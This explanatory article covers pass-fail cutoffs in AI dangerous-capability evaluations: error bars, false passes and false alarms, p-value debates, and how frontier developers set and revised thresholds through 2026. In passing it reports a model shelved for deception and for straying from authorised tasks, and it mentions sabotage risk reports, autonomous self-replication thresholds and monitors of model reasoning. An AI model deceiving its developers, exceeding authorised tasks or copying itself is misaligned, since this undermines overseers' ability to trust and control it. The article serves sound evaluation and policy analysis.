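# Pass-fail cutoffs in AI safety evaluations and the costs of dichotomised evidence

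## What a pass-fail cutoff is

A pass-fail cutoff is a fixed value that an evaluator compares with a test score to reach one of two verdicts. Examination boards use cutoffs to license doctors, scientific journals have long used one to separate findings from noise, and factories use them to accept or reject a production process. In AI safety, evaluators use them mainly in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. A developer runs the model on a set of tasks, counts the successes, and concludes that the model may need stronger safeguards if its score reaches the cutoff. Researchers also use cutoffs for other purposes, such as deciding whether an explanation of a model's inner workings is reliable enough to use.

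In an invented example, a developer writes 50 hacking tasks and treats any model that solves at least half of them as dangerous. The model being tested has a true success rate of 45%, meaning that it would solve 45 in every 100 tasks if the supply of such tasks were unlimited. That rate is below the cutoff, but some sets of 50 will happen to contain more than the usual share of tasks that suit the model. A binomial calculation gives it a 29% chance of scoring at or above the cutoff. With 500 tasks and the same cutoff, the same model's chance of doing so falls to 1.4%.

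### Sampling error and the confidence interval

Sampling error is the gap between the score and the true rate that comes from testing only some of the possible tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, which lets an evaluator estimate the size of the error from the test results. For tasks marked only right or wrong, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between score and true rate) is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. At a share of 45%, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 50 tasks and 2.2 points with 500. The cutoff is 5 points above the true rate in both versions of the test, which is less than one standard error on the short test and more than two on the long one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, because n is under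 a square root.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If the model solves 22 of the 50 tasks, the interval runs from 30% to 58%, which contains the cutoff. If it solves 225 of 500, the interval runs from 41% to 49%, which does not. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that the 95% describes the method. If an evaluator repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. People commonly misread the 95% as the probability that the true rate lies inside a particular interval.

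The usual formula also understates uncertainty on short tests, and tests of specialised abilities tend to be short because experts have to write them. (Bowyer and colleagues mention a contract-reading test, CUAD, whose 510 labelled documents cost an estimated $2 million.) In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely at the extremes. If a model solves none of 50 tasks, its interval has zero width, which implies certainty that it could never solve one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, a slightly longer formula that gives sensible results near 0% and 100%. For 0 out of 50, it runs from 0% to about 7%.

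Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Ten tasks on the same computer network provide less evidence than ten tasks on ten networks, because whatever helps or hinders the model on one task will probably do the same on the others. When Miller accounted for such grouping in DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, the standard error was three times what the simple formula gave.

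The phrase "true success rate" is also ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. The interval for the wider set is broader because it allows for the choice of questions as well as the model's inconsistency from run to run. Re-running the same 50 tasks a hundred times would measure accuracy on those 50 precisely but leave much of the uncertainty about the wider set. For a dangerous ability, accuracy on the wider set is what matters, because an attacker will not confine a model to the developer's tasks.

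Intervals can be wide in practice. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the method's limitations from METR (2026), one of its main authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. A cutoff at a full working day would have fallen well inside the interval. METR publishes its interval, but *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, argues that the evaluation literature has largely omitted error bars and treated its results as exact measurements.

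### Score, cutoff, capability threshold and action

Discussions of AI testing often conflate four things that are separate in the invented case. The score is the measured result, say 25 tasks out of 50. The cutoff is the number the developer compares it with, here 50%. The capability threshold is a description in words of the ability that worries the developer, perhaps "can break into a company's network without expert help", and the cutoff is a numerical stand-in for it. The action is what the developer does next, which might be to delay the release, add safeguards, test further or carry on. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the published policies of twelve developers, defines capability thresholds as the points where specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. That definition links an ability to both a risk and an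 action, and either link could be wrong even if the other is right.

The link between the cutoff and the capability threshold is probably the weakest. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that one of the hardest parts of assessment is deciding what level of test performance shows that a model really lowers the barriers to harm. One common approach is to compare with human experts. If novices with the model's help still do much worse than experts, the developer infers that an obstacle to misuse remains. The report notes that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only as abilities approach expert level. Testing the model on more tasks, say five hundred, would measure its success rate quite precisely but would not show whether 50% was the right cutoff.

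A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, limits expected harm or its probability. Aviation regulators, for example, specify an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have records of past failures and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), so most of them set limits on capabilities, which are easier to measure but only an indirect proxy for risk. For example, the same model might do little damage if offered through a monitored service and much more if anyone could download it.

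Crossing a threshold does not determine what a developer does next. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a sequence in which a model reaches a capability threshold and the developer then judges whether, with safeguards in place, it is safe enough to deploy or train further. A developer can therefore conclude that a model has the dangerous ability and still release it.

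According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document on a model's tests that accompanies its release), the model solved 21 of 45 hard software problems, against a cutoff of more than half, and scored 0.604 on a set of AI research tasks, against a cutoff of 0.6. Anthropic had meant scores above 0.6 to prompt closer scrutiny. Although the second score was above its cutoff, Anthropic judged, with the help of a staff survey, that the model had not crossed the capability threshold.

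### Passes, false passes and false alarms

In a dangerous-capability test, unlike a school examination, a low score is a pass, because the developer reads it as acceptable. Usage varies, and the Frontier Model Forum describes a model as "failing" an assessment when it lacks the ability in question. Where a low score counts as a pass, a model passes if it refuses the tasks or if the testers give it poor instructions and no tools. Evaluators therefore attend closely to elicitation, the effort put into bringing out a model's full ability.

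A false pass occurs when the developer judges a model acceptable even though it is over the limit. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the developer judges a model unacceptable even though it is under the limit, as when the 45% model happens to solve 25 tasks. Repeating the binomial calculation for models of different ability shows that how often either error occurs depends on the length of the test and on how far the model's true rate is from the cutoff.

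| True success rate | Error if the verdict is wrong | Chance of error, 50 tasks | Chance of error, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | false alarm | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 45% | false alarm | 29% | 1.4% |
| 49% | false alarm | 50% | 34% |
| 51% | false pass | 39% | 31% |
| 55% | false pass | 20% | 1.1% |
| 60% | false pass | 6% | under 0.01% |

False alarms are somewhat more likely than false passes at the same distance from the cutoff because the developer counts a score of exactly half as dangerous. Using ten times as many tasks nearly eliminates errors for models 5 points from the cutoff but helps much less for models within a point of it. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) derives the same pattern for factories that approve a manufacturing process when its measured quality reaches a set value. The factory's two error rates vary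 continuously with the true quality and the sample size, so the cutoff alone does not determine the risk of a mistake.

When harmful answers are rare, most tests of an unsafe model can end in a false pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the term "false certification" for cases where testers try to provoke harmful answers, see none, and clear a model that does produce them. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand, a test with 313 prompts would find no harmful answers 73% of the time. The two errors also seldom do equal harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* notes that developers may lean towards testing too many models, because a missed danger has worse consequences than an unnecessary test.

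### P-values, likelihood ratios and reliability coefficients

Other fields have argued over cutoffs for much longer than AI developers have, and their arguments turn on three kinds of number.

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a stated hypothesis, usually "no effect", were true. It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. If a model's true success rate were exactly 50%, it would solve 18 or fewer of the 50 tasks about 3% of the time, so a score of 18 gives a p-value of 0.03, and a score of 19 gives 0.06. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) describes this convention as circular, since teachers teach it because scientists and journals use it, and scientists use it because they were taught it.

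A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. A score of 22 out of 50 is 3.3 times as probable if the model's true rate is 45% than if it is 55%. A score of 25 is equally probable under both, so the ratio is 1 and the score favors neither hypothesis, but the model still counts as dangerous under the developer's rule.

A reliability coefficient, usually between 0 and 1, measures how consistent scores are across items, raters or repetitions. If a developer gave a dozen models two versions of the hacking test, a coefficient near 1 would mean that the models' scores had nearly the same order and spacing on both. The coefficient describes the whole group, so a test with a high coefficient can still put a model near the cutoff on the wrong side.

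### Three positions on cutoffs

One position is that developers should fix the cutoff before they run the test. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without limits set in advance, decisions about safeguards tend to become ad hoc. Another is to derive the cutoff from the costs of wrongful approval and wrongful rejection. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) does this for factory processes, with a rule that lowers the tolerable probability of failure as wrongful approval becomes more expensive relative to wrongful rejection. The third is that evaluators should report graded evidence, such as an estimate with its interval or a likelihood ratio, without a cutoff, because the strength of evidence "really is continuous, rather than discrete", as *The Story Behind the ASA Statement on P-Values* in Amstat News puts it.

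## How frontier developers have used cutoffs

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, began by setting limits in advance. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy based on what Anthropic (2026) later called if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a stated level of ability, for example in the biology needed for weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It set detailed requirements for ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

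Anthropic hoped that its own staff would build safeguards faster if a launch depended on them. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Persuading outsiders required a clear verdict, since they have little reason to act when a model may or may not have crossed the threshold.

### From fixed tests to a case for safety

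According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2023 policy set specific rules for testing, including evaluations every three months, 1% of compute for elicitation, and a sixfold "buffer", a margin of scale between the models under test and a model that would reach the threshold. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that the latest round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason in steps. In one domain, the testers had not designed their evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

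In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Instead, it would make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below each threshold. It explained that a predefined test might miss a new danger or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

The same revision downgraded a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Reaching it would now prompt further testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic had decided that a model at the level it first chose did not need ASL-3 safeguards. The company had put the threshold in the wrong place, so better measurement would not have helped.

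At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers signed commitments on frontier safety. The central one was to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). That describes a risk threshold, but most companies responded with capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve policies published after the summit and found none that expressed the tolerable risk as a combination of probability and severity.

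### The thresholds in words

The three best-known policies have all changed since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and was still the newest version listed on the company's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* in July. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August the company was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

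| Area | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons of catastrophic potential | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
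| Novel weapons | Can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle unaided | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does the equivalent against many hardened critical systems, unaided | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
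| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation | High: equals a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress accelerates substantially beyond historical rates, or a model can automate any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost |

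OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refer to expected harm, which also depends on who gets access and how well defended the targets are. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's, as Anterola and colleagues point out. The baselines differ too. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A fixed baseline keeps a threshold from rising as ordinary tools improve.

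Google DeepMind added a lower tier in 2026, called Tracked Capability Levels. In biology, the new level covers a material risk of attacks that would do "significant but not severe" harm. The policy now has two limits in biology instead of one, though neither is numerical.

Numbers appear mainly in the thresholds for AI research. Anthropic counts a cost within a factor of five as competitive. It defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one, which its own example shows to be demanding. If the usual yearly gain came from three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, a normal year would be worth a factor of 9 and a doubled year 9 × 9, or 81. Even so, Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Someone had asked, in effect, whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other causes slowed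 it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### How the words became numbers

The biology thresholds use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", and someone has to decide what test result would satisfy them. Few companies do so in their published policies. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds. None scored above 10% on quantitative targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round the safeguards may succeed. Most of these policies therefore put no number on either the "if" or the "then" of their if-then commitments.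 The scores reflect only what companies had written down, so a company with strict internal cutoffs could still score badly. The assessments also predate the 2026 versions of the policies.

OpenAI sets numerical cutoffs for individual tests. Its 2025 framework describes automated "scalable evaluations", each with an "indicative threshold", a level of performance chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the panel may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability. It can also decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The panel makes its finding through "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

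Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" in a similar way. It sets them so that a model should not reach the critical level between two full assessments without first triggering an alert. The thresholds may draw on expert opinion as well as scores. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, the company may respond by updating the alert threshold. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether such an update was sensible recalibration or a way to avoid an inconvenient result.

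Anthropic's published cutoffs are easier to examine. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 hard software problems. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 33% to 61%, so the test could not show whether the model's true rate was above or below the cutoff. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, gives the reasoning behind software tests of this kind. Anthropic treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as an early checkpoint, because a model without it could not plausibly automate the job of an entry-level researcher, which was the actual threshold. A low score therefore supported a pass, but a high score showed only that Anthropic needed to look further. Anthropic took the same view when the model scored just above the cutoff on the AI research tasks.

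Two tests of hacking ability from April 2026 show how much can depend on whether a company has set a threshold at all. Both used a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the Wilson intervals are wide and overlap (6% to 51% for GPT-5.5 and 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview), which leaves some doubt about which model was better, but both could sometimes complete the task. OpenAI had committed beforehand to act on such a result, and it classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, which brought added safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anterola and colleagues, who compare the two cases, note that no protocol in Anthropic's policy was activated, because the policy had no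 cyber threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had listed cyber operations as an ability that could pose serious risks but set no threshold for them, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

### Safeguards without a finding of danger

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if testers could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. This rule makes false alarms more likely and false passes less likely, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model under the existing safeguards.

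In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as over the lower weapons threshold, as a precaution, and switched on ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Later that year OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, also as a precaution, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met that threshold, in a statement quoted by Anterola and colleagues. Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's biological threshold.

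These decisions became common because tests became saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the results to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models had enough biological knowledge to do well on most of the tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly from such tests that the risk was low, but it also could not argue that the risk was high, because answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. A low score on a quiz is far more probable from a model that cannot help a weapon-maker than from one that can, but a high score may be nearly as probable from either. The likelihood ratio for a high score is then close to 1, so the result provides almost no evidence either way.

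Harder tests could help, but they can be slow and inconclusive. Anthropic supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, but described the results as ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. A finding that an older model was safe would not establish that its successors are, although a finding of real danger would presumably apply to them too.

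The same difficulty arose with AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for any model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not that model crossed the threshold.

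Sometimes the problem was the threshold's wording. In April 2026, Anthropic's upper weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, read literally, this described that model "and many models already". It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and it rewrote the definition in May.

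The new threshold is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number (for example, "hundreds") of world-leading specialists. It is more precise and probably describes the danger better. But Anthropic changed the wording after finding that a model met the old threshold as written and deciding that the wording was wrong, so outside readers have to take the company's account of its original intention on trust.

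### The "zone of ambiguity" and version 3

Anthropic described this experience when it announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. It had found levels set in advance "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached the thresholds, but no one could establish whether they had crossed them. The company called the situation in biology a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic had dealt with the ambiguity internally by switching on safeguards as a precaution, but this approach failed outside the company because "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument for asking governments and competitors to take burdensome action. Anthropic listed two further obstacles: American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth and away from regulation, and the safeguards needed at higher levels might be beyond any single company. For example, RAND, a US research institute,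 had described its highest standard for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) as "currently not possible".

These obstacles make it harder to handle uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a cutoff. Anthropic had found that it could implement ASL-3 safeguards without what it considered an unreasonable burden, so it could treat a model as dangerous even when it was unsure. If the next level of safeguards is impossible to build, the same precaution means halting work on a model that may be harmless.

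Version 3 keeps capability thresholds but changes their consequences. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy lists safeguards that the company plans to adopt regardless of its competitors, and more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its serious competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched them. It may also choose to pause in other circumstances.

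The policy is also less specific about tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A developer should instead make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic supports its own arguments with Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover its models' capabilities, how they might cause harm, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. A separate roadmap sets public safety goals, which Anthropic describes as nonbinding. External review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model over the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The company's oversight trust can also request a review.

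The zone of ambiguity explains only part of this rewrite. Anthropic had already given up fixed tests sixteen months earlier. The rewrite also weakened what happens when a model is clearly over a limit, which doubt about borderline models does not justify. Anthropic bases that change on the argument about competitors. It reasons that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether that argument is right is a separate question from whether precise cutoffs are desirable or workable.

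Anthropic acknowledges in the policy itself that flexible argument has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues had similarly criticised the earlier policies for frequently using phrases like "as appropriate", which made it hard to establish whether a company had kept its word. Risk Reports give outsiders more to judge than a bare verdict would, but there is no agreed standard for judging it.

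### Late 2026

After the rewrite, Anthropic still judged its models against the two weapons thresholds. According to its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the upper threshold, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November verdict but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. If ability rose in large steps, a model could be well above the threshold even though the previous release was well below it.

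OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after a few days of testing the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had Critical ability in cybersecurity, the top level on its scale. Earlier models had reached only High. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra's level still undecided, OpenAI took partial measures. It tightened security around the model, monitored all of its work as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

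A further restriction followed on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the early evidence on Astra and a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek also reported a new rule that stops a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is false. This resembles Anthropic's old rule for doubtful models, but a false alarm here interrupts a process and may waste some computing time.

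On 1 September, 25 days after announcing its doubts, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that further tests had settled the question. It now believed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, and it described stronger safeguards for a release. Anthropic, by contrast, had been working under similar doubt in biology since May 2025. Part of the reason for the difference may be that an evaluator can watch a model break into a realistic test network, while the equivalent test in biology needs people, a laboratory and many months.

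The decision that did stop a release concerned a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI's 2025 framework has only a verbal standard for such behaviour, under which a developer might argue that a model shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

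## The case for cutoffs fixed in advance

A company that has just finished training a model has spent heavily on it and has competitors close behind. If its staff decide only then what a test result means, they can nearly always find a reason to read a doubtful score as a pass, such as that the tasks were unrealistic or that real targets are better defended. A company that fixes the cutoff beforehand could still choose a lenient one, but it wouldn't know how lenient the cutoff had to be for the model to pass.

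Publishing the cutoff also lets outsiders who never see the company's internal discussions compare a reported score with it, whereas they can do little to check a claim that the company weighed all the evidence. It also gives competitors a common stopping point, so each can stop there expecting the others to do the same.

### A test as a rule with known error rates

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave the argument a mathematical form in 1933. They treated a statistical test as a rule for choosing between two actions, depending on whether the data fall in a certain range. A designer can calculate how often a rule will be wrong over many uses and choose one that is wrong rarely enough, although no rule guarantees the right answer in a particular case. A type I error is rejecting the tested hypothesis when it is true, and a type II error is failing to reject it when it is false.

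A drug trial usually tests the hypothesis that the drug has no effect. For safety questions, Neyman instead tested the hypothesis that a risk exists, as the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo points out in a discussion below her blog post *“A megateam of reproducibility-minded scientists” look to lowering the p-value* (Mayo, 2017). A type I error then meant missing a real danger, and the designer fixed the rate of that error first.

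In the invented hacking test, the tested hypothesis would be that the model's true success rate is at least 50%, and a type I error would be a false pass. The developer's original rule cleared any model that solved fewer than 25 of the 50 tasks, so a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would get a false pass 44% of the time. To bring this below 5%, the developer must clear only models that solve 18 tasks or fewer, which gives a false-pass rate of 3.2%. This stricter rule causes more false alarms, and a model with a true rate of 40% would now be stopped 66% of the time. The developer can reduce both errors only by using more tasks. With 220 tasks and a rule that clears models solving 97 or fewer, the 50% model passes less than 5% of the time and the 40% model is stopped less than 10% of the time.

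These rates depend on the whole procedure, including what the developer would have done if the result had been different. Suppose the developer writes ten 50-task tests and reports only the most favourable result. Each test has a 3.2% chance of clearing the 50% model, but the chance that at least one of the ten clears it is 28%. The developer therefore has to fix the tasks, the number of attempts and when testing stops in advance, as well as the cutoff.

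In a discussion on the philosophy blog Brains, Kenny Easwaran notes that this kind of test is ideally suited to a sequence of final decisions about similar cases, such as whether to treat each of a series of patients. In most research, one study feeds into the next and nobody has to make a final decision. Releasing a model is closer to treating a patient, since the developer must either do it or not. But a developer tests far fewer models than a hospital treats patients, and it changes its tests from one model to the next, so a long-run error rate is a less reliable guide for AI than for medicine.

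### Moving the line for p-values

When a group of scientists called in 2019 for journals to abandon the term "statistically significant", the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis objected in *Nature* that this would allow more bias. He regarded significance as an imperfect obstacle to unfounded claims. Researchers in many fields can analyse their data in many ways and have strong reasons to want a positive result. Unless they state beforehand a rule that their study could fail, they can argue from almost any result to the conclusion they preferred. Ioannidis wanted better rules, set before the analysis, and his argument does not depend on 0.05 being the right threshold.

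Two years earlier, Ioannidis had been one of 72 researchers who proposed lowering the p-value cutoff for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. In a summary on Brains, Daniel Benjamin and five of his co-authors argue that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence. If an effect was as likely to be real as not before the study, a p-value of 0.05 raises the odds that it is real to only between 2.5:1 and 3.4:1. A p-value of 0.005 raises them to between 14:1 and 26:1.

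The difference matters most where researchers test many ideas that turn out to be wrong. Suppose they test 1,100 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and detect every true one. With a cutoff of 0.05, the 1,000 false hypotheses yield 50 significant results, so a third of the 150 significant results are false. With a cutoff of 0.005, they yield 5, and the false share drops to about 5%. The stricter cutoff requires samples about 70% larger to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. Under the proposal, results between the two cutoffs would form a middle category, "suggestive".

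Mayo doesn't object to demanding smaller p-values, but she rejects this argument for doing so. It relies on treating each hypothesis as a draw from an urn in which about 90% are false, and in her view that proportion doesn't measure how well anyone has tested a particular hypothesis. She defends error control instead, the requirement that a method seldom lead researchers to a false claim. Cherry-picking, multiple testing and stopping when the data look good all undermine it, and a lower cutoff does not fix them. Stan Young replied that he had examined more than 50 observational papers and found that the typical one had about 9,000 possible questions under consideration. If the researchers tested them all and no effect was real, a cutoff of 0.05 would still produce about 450 significant results, and a cutoff of 0.005 would produce about 45.

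Mayo does not defend bright lines as such. She recommends reporting which effect sizes the data indicate well and which they indicate poorly. She also warns against making it too hard to establish harm, since a company accused of poisoning people would benefit from a stricter standard of proof. Likewise, if AI evaluators had to reach p < 0.005 before they could call a model dangerous, they would miss more dangerous models.

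A cutoff can be fixed in advance without being the same for everyone. Ronald Fisher, whose work did much to establish the 5% convention, wrote that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for all circumstances. Benjamin and his co-authors argue separately for a shared cutoff. Researchers must agree on which cutoff to use, and each is tempted to keep the easier one while others adopt the harder. A common standard addresses both problems, and two fields already have one. Geneticists have for years required p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁸ in genome-wide searches, and Benjamin and his co-authors credit this rule with helping to make a field notorious for false positives reliable. Particle physicists require p-values below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ before they announce a discovery.

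### A limit for all AI developers

AI companies face the same difficulty with higher stakes, because a lab that stops at a strict limit falls behind those that continue. In 2023, Anthropic hoped other companies would follow the example of its if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated such commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that they also let people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive agree on what to do if they do. The sceptics expect the promise to demand little of them.

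In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure on which labs could base a shared limit. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

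*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

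OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules, and said OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

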